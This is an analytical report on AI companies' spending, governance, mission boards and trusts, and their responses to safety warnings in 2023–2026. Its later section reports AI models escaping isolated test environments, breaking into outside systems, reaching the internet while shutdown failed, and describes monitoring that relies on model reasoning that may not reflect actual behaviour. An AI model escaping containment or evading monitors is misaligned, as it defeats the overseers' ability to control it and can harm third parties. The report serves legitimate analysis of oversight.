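Anthropic does not meet the first condition for escalation, because slower growth from such a high rate is not clear evidence of failure. Its situation also differs from Staw's experiments, in which students could always withhold the second payment after hearing bad news. Anthropic has already given up much of its option to stop by signing contracts, though no serious bad news has arrived. If demand falls, the decision to sign them will be the one worth examining.

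### xAI's spending within SpaceX

The test is difficult to apply to xAI because its parent, SpaceX, also launches rockets and sells internet access. SpaceX plans capital expenditure of up to about $90 billion in 2026, judging by the total of $828 billion mentioned earlier, which includes SpaceX and about $740 billion from the four largest technology companies.

In October SpaceX announced a deal to lease AI chips and servers that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy. Almazora puts the total principal payments at about $40 billion. The deal spreads the cost over time, but it does not show whether earlier chips have earned back their cost.

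SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's direct competitors. xAI may have less use for its data centres than Musk expected, or Anthropic may just have offered a good price during a shortage. Either way, renting out the capacity is consistent with the forward-looking rule if a rival can make better use of it. A founder determined above all else to justify his own AI models would be less likely to rent capacity to a competitor.

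### Founder-controlled companies against the others

If founder control encourages overspending, Meta and Alphabet should be increasing their capital expenditure faster than Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling shareholder. The table uses the companies' reported spending and their forecasts as of late October 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the table shows its spending by calendar year instead.

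| Company | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | 2026 plan, $ billion | Growth in 2025 | Planned growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 39 | 72 | up to 145 | 84% | 101% |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | up to 205 | 74% | 124% |
| Amazon | 83 | 131 | about 220 | 58% | 68% |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 | 56% | 44% |

Together, the two founder-controlled companies plan to spend 114% more in 2026 than in 2025, and the other two plan to spend 57% more. Even at the bottom of its range, $135 billion, Meta's spending would grow by 87%, more than Amazon's.

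Four companies are too few to show much, though. Even if control made no difference, Meta and Alphabet would take the top two places one time in six, since four companies form six possible pairs. The same ranking in 2025 adds little evidence, because most of the reasons for fast growth in one year carry over into the next.

There are also other explanations. Amazon and Microsoft started from a higher level, which makes rapid percentage growth harder. Microsoft also rents a lot of capacity from other companies, not all of which counts as capital expenditure. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, which is a good reason to build quickly, and its chief executive is not a founder.

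Fast growth in spending is not in itself escalation of commitment. How companies respond to bad news is a fairer test, and the last downturn gives little support to the theory that founder control leads to escalation. In 2023 capital expenditure fell by about 12% at Meta and 17% at Amazon, where much of the earlier spending had gone on warehouses. It rose slightly at Alphabet and a lot at Microsoft. Founder control did not stop Meta from cutting its total spending, but it did protect one project, the metaverse, which company totals don't show.

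Microsoft is the clearest example of a large AI spender pulling back. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. In March they estimated it had dropped about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Microsoft confirmed in April that it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including a $1 billion development in Ohio. The analysts thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed, partly because it had decided not to supply some of the computing power OpenAI wanted for training.

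A company following the forward-looking rule would make these kinds of cuts, dropping early-stage projects with most of their costs still to come. Other buyers were also available, and according to TD Cowen, Google and Meta took over some of the capacity.

But within months Microsoft was short of capacity. Its quarterly capital expenditure rose from $21 billion at the start of 2025 to $37.5 billion at the end. In September it signed a $17.4 billion contract to rent computing power from Nebius, a smaller company, and it later told investors that the shortage would last until at least the middle of 2026. The pullback may have been a mistake, although the cancelled projects might have been in the wrong places or suited only to training. The episode shows that a widely held company can change direction quickly, but that stopping early risks leaving it short of capacity.

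### Can investors and lenders force a stop?

Although Zuckerberg can ignore a shareholder vote, he cannot force anyone to lend Meta money. This hardly mattered in 2022, because advertising revenue covered all of Meta's spending. By late 2025, Meta had decided that it needed outside capital, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). In May 2026, managers gave the board forecasts showing that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

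Meta's dependence on outside money could have weakened Zuckerberg's control. The company bought back $26.3 billion of its shares in 2025, which helped keep his voting power high, but then stopped for four quarters to save cash. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told a committee of directors he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. After eight months of talks, he and the committee agreed on a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta will distribute in January 2027 and can then sell to raise money.

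Gerut reports that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. His refusal to give up even part of that margin suggests he values control very highly. A possible wealth tax in California gave him another motive, since he can sell some of the new shares to pay it without losing votes.

The new shares will tend to widen the wedge. Suppose Meta sells non-voting shares equal to a quarter of its existing shares. Zuckerberg's claim on the profits would fall from 13.4% to 10.7%, but he would keep 60.6% of the votes. By the wedge formula, he would then accept a 25% larger loss to the company for the same private benefits. Outside investors can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price, but once they have bought the shares, they have no more say than before.

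In October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, including as much as $60 billion from the non-voting shares. The committee accepted that Meta had enough money for its current needs but wanted to act before rivals used up the available capital. Its filing cited "an increasingly challenging environment for raising capital". Alphabet had already sold $84.75 billion of shares in June. Raising money early is prudent, but it also makes it harder for investors to restrain a company by refusing to fund it after a bad year, because the company already has their money.

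Even if outsiders refused to provide more money, Meta could keep spending. Its operations generated $96.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, or about $129 billion at an annual rate, which would cover most of the $135 billion to $145 billion it plans to spend this year. Investors could therefore prevent Meta from expanding much further, but they could not force a large retreat unless advertising revenue also fell. However, meeting its future commitments, which Almazora puts at about $825 billion, would take more than six years of operating cash at that rate.

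OpenAI is much more exposed than Meta. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's survival did not depend on AI, but that it was an open question how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances said that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate. Investors' reluctance may therefore limit OpenAI's new commitments well before it threatens the existing ones.

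Bad news about OpenAI also affects its suppliers. On 4 December, after the report of flat revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%. Nvidia's chief executive had also had a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI was not the only cause. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a supplier to raise money for data centres, which could slow construction even if OpenAI wanted to continue.

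A single lender can do little to stop an AI company's spending while others are willing to lend, so lenders can force a stop only if most of them refuse at about the same time. In December 2025, the investment firm Blue Owl decided not to finance a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle was planning for OpenAI. Oracle said the project was going ahead with a different partner.

Suppliers may keep financing AI companies after lenders have stopped. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have reportedly expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares between them, and Broadcom has agreed to take Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. Suppose a supplier spends $4 billion making chips and lends a customer the full $10 billion price. If the supplier has no other buyer for the chips, the deal is worthwhile as long as it expects to recover more than $4 billion. A bank making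 the same loan would need to expect all $10 billion back, ignoring interest.

During a shortage, the supplier could sell the same chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash, so it should lend as carefully as the bank. It has more reason to lend freely once demand weakens and unsold chips pile up. Supplier finance could therefore keep an AI company spending when other investors most want it to stop.

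## Do boards and trusts with a safety mission change decisions?

Investors and lenders can restrain an AI company by withholding money, but they have little reason to stop a profitable model that might hurt other people. Mission guardians, such as Anthropic's trustees, are supposed to provide that restraint. Some critics expect them to give way whenever the mission becomes expensive. Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* of the opposite danger, that guardians will use their power in ways that hurt both investors and the mission.

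### The pull towards profit

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time. Their explanation assumes that people care about harm mainly when they feel responsible for it, and it does not require shareholders to be selfish.

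Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each, and a bidder who would run it less scrupulously offers $110. The change would do $30 of damage per share to other people, and each shareholder minds that damage half as much as losing the same amount of their own money. A sole owner would refuse, because a gain of $10 a share does not make up for damage that feels like a loss of $15. But someone who owns one share in a million hardly affects whether the bid succeeds, so she can take the extra $10 without feeling responsible. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even though every shareholder wanted it to fail. Directors who foresee this may make the company less scrupulous themselves, leaving a bidder with nothing to gain.

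Hart and Zingales suggested shifting power from scattered shareholders to a founder with extra votes, or to a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people. AI companies pay many of their staff and some of their suppliers partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" want profits as much as any investor does, and the company cannot operate without them. Researchers have more leverage than investors, who can only sell their shares, because they can take their skills to a competitor.

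OpenAI's history supports much of this argument. It began in 2015 as a charity that meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so its directors created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. A cap of 100 times the $13 billion that Microsoft eventually committed would have been $1.3 trillion, too high to matter for many years. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, after the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on the change.

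OpenAI removed the limit on profits because it needed capital. It also planned to end the charity's control of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The charity kept control because public officials could object.

Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor. Under the arrangements its advisers described in 2023, the company and its large, long-standing shareholders could sue the trustees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed a profitable, unsafe strategy.

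One option in the chapter is paying staff in shares, with the number depending on the company's safety record. Such awards usually pay out after three years, which is too soon to reflect a danger that takes ten years to appear. Someone also has to judge the record, and a board that has already drifted from its safety mission would be a poor choice.

A company could also issue low-interest debt that converts into shares if it abandons its mission. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and owes $1 billion, leaving $9 billion for its shareholders, and abandoning the mission would raise its worth to $12 billion. With ordinary debt, the shareholders would then have $11 billion. If the debt instead converted into 30% of the shares, they would have 70% of $12 billion, or $8.4 billion, which is less than they would have by keeping to the mission. The chapter doubts that enough lenders would accept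 low interest for the sake of a mission, and AI companies need far more money now than when it was written.

### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little. But little stops guardians from acting recklessly, because nobody can write a contract that rewards them for benefiting humanity, and often nobody can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter identify three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that at the first two, the guardians put investors at risk and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

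In 2000, Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics. To secure the deal, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

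For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, Unilever kept it open because the directors objected.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. Its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not stop supplying the settlements there, because Israeli law forbids refusing customers based on where they live. The company therefore said it would not renew his licence. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors publicly disowned the statement.

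At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Unilever faced lawsuits and consumer boycotts. Fried and Reiter also mention that its market value fell by almost $10 billion. That figure probably overstates the damage, since Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time and faced higher commodity costs. New York's state pension fund sold $111 million of shares, less than 0.1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022, but he had just failed in an expensive attempt to buy a consumer health business.

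In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales but helped to make them permanent. They sued, and Unilever settled by agreeing to donate $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and, after an amendment, to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almonds or to support the farmers, which brought the total for causes the directors supported to at least $25 million. Fried and Reiter concede that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

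Directors charged with protecting a mission may be as prone to escalation as executives. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever again in November 2024, partly over donations it had blocked, although an arbitrator had already ruled in Unilever's favour on an earlier set. In December 2025 Unilever finished transferring its ice-cream brands to a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the Ben & Jerry's board chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and in early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

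These guardians had a much weaker position than those at an AI company. They could object publicly, but Unilever ran the business and could give away the part in dispute. OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the company, so their defeat is more surprising.

### How OpenAI's directors lost

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chair. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission, and OpenAI had told every investor that it would be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

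The directors had several reasons to doubt what Altman told them. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, based mostly on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

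| November 2023 | What the directors did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | Dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive | Brockman resigned; Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice |
| 18th | Discussed Altman's return | Investors and senior managers pressed for it |
| 19th | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch | Microsoft prepared to hire Altman and Brockman |
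| 20th | Stood by the dismissal | Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft; Murati and Sutskever signed the letter |
| 22nd | Agreed to reinstate Altman; all but D'Angelo left the board | Altman and Brockman returned |

More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a threat to leave. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports nearly 670 from 700. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had said a few months earlier that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

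Money clearly mattered. After Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing their own stakes at zero. After he returned, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

But some employees signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less to take safety seriously. Amoral drift cannot fully explain the reversal if even people who shared the directors' aims thought Altman's return would do less harm.

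### What the witnesses said in 2026

The OpenAI directors' reasons for dismissing Altman came out in far more detail than before at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, which began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused the defendants of betraying its charitable mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected his case in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but it was not deciding whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

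Murati's testimony bears most directly on safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that this was incorrect and that she did not believe he had been telling the truth. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026), she says he told different people opposite things.

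The directors relied heavily on insiders. Toner testified that the move against Altman started partly when Sutskever confided in her (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to lose than OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year when Altman was dismissed. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

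Murati and Sutskever were not neutral witnesses. Both run AI companies that could compete with OpenAI, although Sutskever also still had a financial stake in OpenAI. But they had raised their concerns before they left, when they could have lost a great deal in a dispute.

It is less clear that the dismissal was about safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Murati's example suggests that the two causes are hard to separate, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive says about a safety review cannot judge whether a model is safe to release.

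### What a board needs to make a decision stick

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked much of what they needed to use it. They relied for information on two of his senior colleagues rather than on Altman himself, but within three days both colleagues were calling for his return. A safety team that reports directly to the board, outside testers and a protected channel for complaints would be more reliable. The directors also needed better information about their own position. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests they were too far from the daily business to realise how staff and Microsoft would react.

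The board had technical expertise, since Sutskever was a leading AI scientist and Toner studied AI policy, but it had less experience of removing a chief executive. Sutskever said in a deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and said that nobody had clearly explained to him how Altman had lacked candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The staff heard little more than Nadella did, and with so little evidence of wrongdoing, they had few reasons to accept losing their leader and perhaps most of their savings.

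A board also needs a credible replacement who knows why the old chief executive is leaving and is willing to stay. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days. Finding a lasting successor before removing Altman would have been difficult, because he might have heard about the search and organised his supporters sooner. Always having an agreed emergency successor, as many large companies do, would partly solve this.

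Finally, enough of the staff have to comply with the decision. They are more likely to if they lose less money by it, which favors paying them more in cash and less in shares. It also favors using smaller powers, since refusing to release one model doesn't require replacing the chief executive and leaves everyone's shares worth something. The failure in 2023 is therefore stronger evidence against the power to dismiss the chief executive than against a committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI's now can.

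### How much do two failures prove?

Self-appointed guardians have controlled some large companies for decades. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to run a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and spends its dividends largely on medical research and other good causes. Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure investors in OpenAI, because the trust and the foundation both need profits to fund their work and so want much the same thing as other shareholders. The examples show that guardians can be competent owners, but not what guardians would do if their mission required a large loss.

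Research on foundation-owned companies, most of it from Europe, suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. That is a reason for concern about OpenAI, where the two boards overlap heavily. Such companies also seem to do better when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will do so while they serve one-year terms.

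Excluding foundations like these leaves two failures among companies whose investors could not remove the guardians. If such a company had only a 22% chance of a public crisis, the first two would both have one about 5% of the time. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without a public crisis, longer than any leading AI start-up has existed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well indefinitely elsewhere, but point out that nobody in 2000 could have predicted what Ben & Jerry's directors would be fighting about in 2021.

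The harm at OpenAI is also debatable. Investors faced a serious risk of losing everything, but the share sale three months later suggests they lost little. Fried and Reiter argue that the crisis may have made the company less safe, because Sutskever, Murati and most of the old directors left. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020 without a boardroom crisis, so some of the later departures might have happened anyway.

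Another reply is that outsiders hear about guardians only when something goes wrong. If Unilever did keep the Waterbury factory open because the directors objected, the guardians succeeded, and the public learned of it only because the two sides later went to court. An AI company's directors might likewise persuade a chief executive to delay a model without anyone announcing it.

Guardians may even change decisions without saying anything. Suppose a chief executive would gain the equivalent of $20 million personally from releasing a model, but would lose $80 million in reputation and influence if the board publicly refused. If q is the chance of refusal, proposing the release is worthwhile only if

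(1 − q) × 20 > q × 80

which is true when q is below 20%. A board that would refuse a quarter of such releases might therefore never have to refuse one. Fried and Reiter rely on similar reasoning when they argue that Anthropic's kill switch restrains its trustees without anyone using it. If an unused kill switch can influence trustees, an unused veto can influence a chief executive.

Deterrence requires a credible threat, though, and OpenAI's directors probably weakened theirs when they dismissed Sam Altman and he was reinstated. A chief executive who expects the staff to reverse any dismissal has less to fear. Boards and trusts that do nothing can also claim to be deterring bad proposals, since outsiders can't tell whether a board that never objects is highly effective or idle. Companies could help by publishing how often managers changed, delayed or withdrew a proposal after consulting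 the board or trust.

### The trade-off in a kill switch

A kill switch protects investors by letting them remove guardians who make mistakes, but investors can also use it when the guardians are right. Suppose guardians make 100 decisions that sacrifice profit for safety, of which 60 are sound and 40 are mistaken. The table compares a kill switch that investors can use easily with one that requires a much larger majority.

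| | Easy to use | Hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken decisions reversed, out of 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Sound decisions reversed, out of 60 | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong outcomes in total | 22 | 23 |

The two rules produce almost the same number of wrong outcomes, so the choice depends on which kind of error does more harm. If letting a mistaken decision stand costs investors $1 billion and reversing a sound one costs the public $10 billion, the easy rule costs $184 billion in total and the hard rule $50 billion. This may be one reason Anthropic's advisers planned for the required majority to rise as the technology grew more powerful.

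Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of investors would remove guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger. Even investors who wanted to might fear public criticism or government intervention. Their view is plausible for a catastrophe that would also hurt the investors, but less convincing for smaller harms to other people, because investors would bear the cost of preventing those harms and receive little of the benefit.

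Their analysis also predates Anthropic's stock-market listing, which left the founders and employees, rather than outside investors, with the power to overrule the trust. Under the theory of amoral drift, employees who own shares are among the people most likely to resist an expensive safety decision.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. The committee would keep up with the risks using in-house and outside experts, recommend a system of safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit committees that listed American companies already use to oversee their accounts and handle whistleblower complaints.

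The committee would give a board expertise and better information, two of the things OpenAI's directors needed. It would do less to secure a credible successor or the staff's cooperation, and it could recommend rules but not halt a release on its own. A founder who chooses the directors would also have great influence over who sat on the committee. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, but the association's members invest in start-ups and might prefer accommodating candidates.

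Independent experts can also fail when managers control what information they see. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had an audit committee led by an accounting expert and former dean of Stanford's business school. An AI safety committee would need its own access to test results and to the people who run the tests.

A state law for start-ups would not cover Meta or Alphabet, and companies can reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in 2024, moving from Delaware to Texas. More fundamentally, a careful board can stop only its own company. Suppose five companies each plan to release a model that carries an independent 5% chance of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 23%. If a board stops one of the releases, the chance falls only to about 19%, and perhaps by less if customers move to the other four companies. A rule that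 halved the risk at all five would reduce the overall chance to about 12%.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued for public regulation in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2023). He wrote that even creative governance structures would struggle to control the profit motive. He added that legal systems usually handle catastrophic risks with extraordinary controls, like those for nuclear weapons and biological hazards, and that AI safety deserves a similar effort. Toner and McCauley, who had tried to exercise private control themselves, likewise argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves.

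Regulators can set the same limits for every competitor in a country, and employees cannot reverse a legal order by threatening to join another company there. But regulators also need independent information and technical staff, and the delegation of safety checks to Boeing's own employees showed how easily a regulator can come to depend on the company it oversees. Tallarita accepted that good corporate governance could help in the transition to public control. Until governments have the powers and expertise they need, the companies' own directors and managers will largely determine whether a dangerous model stays unreleased.

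## How have AI companies responded to safety warnings?

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026 and explained its reasons both times. The first warning came in July, when models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restarted them one at a time as it secured them.

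On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. That is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on dangerous capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

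OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers. If OpenAI monitors $1 billion of computing a year, the system costs it about another $200 million, and this expense continues, unlike that of the pause.

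OpenAI did not hold Astra back for long. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so, and promised stronger safeguards. It had launched the model by 11 September. The framework allowed the launch as long as OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

### The September halt

On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet, although it was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes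 that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, they took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October. The wider halt may have lasted only about six days, however, because OpenAI announced it on 25 September and, according to the incident report, stopped the affected run before the others.

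OpenAI also decided not to resume the affected run and planned a new one with more work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. It therefore wrote off whatever the old run had cost, which is the opposite of the sunk-cost fallacy. But the company did not disclose the amount, and abandoning a run in its first days would have been much easier than abandoning a nearly finished one.

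It is unclear who made these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. The August announcement does not mention the committee, which may have pressed for the pause in private or only heard about it.

Staff may have had more influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including the head of safety systems, and quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom arguing that more researchers would have left without a pause. In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which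 the company denies.

### The rules OpenAI wrote afterwards

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is too weak. In the research stage, where the company does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains models offline.

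A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. That is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start with the order, and in September most of the delay came before anyone gave one. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's systems now also halt a job automatically, without waiting for an order, when they detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and found further weaknesses to fix.

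Two limits remain. Much of the monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and research cited by Fortune (2026), some of it by Anthropic, shows that this text does not always accurately reflect what the model is doing. The second limit is the standard of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as a goal. Until OpenAI meets that goal, its reviewers will be approving runs on weaker evidence than the company thinks desirable.

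In July 2025, OpenAI had also delayed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that Altman postponed it for further safety tests without setting a new date. It came out in early August, about three weeks late. The delay was short even though the case for waiting was unusually strong, since a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

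### Anthropic's restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in widely used software. The company gave access only to about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws first, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to sell equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

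Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, did not require any of this. The company's managers chose to go further than their rules, and nothing in the announcement suggested that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had asked them to.

The sacrifice is hard to measure. Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary customers, but Mythos Preview was expensive to run and the company was short of computing capacity for much of the year, so it might not have been able to serve many customers anyway. The restricted release also attracted enormous attention and put the model in the hands of some of the world's largest software buyers. The caution may have been sincere despite these advantages, but they make the case weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint were plainly bad for business.

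Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during some tests, after someone mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On 14 August the company published a 186-page report and argued that the safeguards in it made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI, by contrast, announced a pause four days later.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses may have been more similar than the announcements suggested. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from products to safety and reliability, froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT throughout. Both companies stopped some work, but Axios observes that neither stopped altogether.

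### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

Meta's child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to AI companions that could hold romantic or sexual conversations involving minors, according to internal messages that became public in January 2026. The messages came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general brought against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms.

According to notes of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed. In March an employee wrote that the team had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but managers in the AI division had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had picked misleading extracts, and that the same documents showed Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers. The messages are also other people's accounts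 of his views, but they consistently describe the decision as his, and there is no sign that the board took part.

Meta changed its chatbot rules only after outsiders learned of them. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages and, within weeks, began training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers. In October it promised parental controls. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension came roughly two years after the first internal objections.

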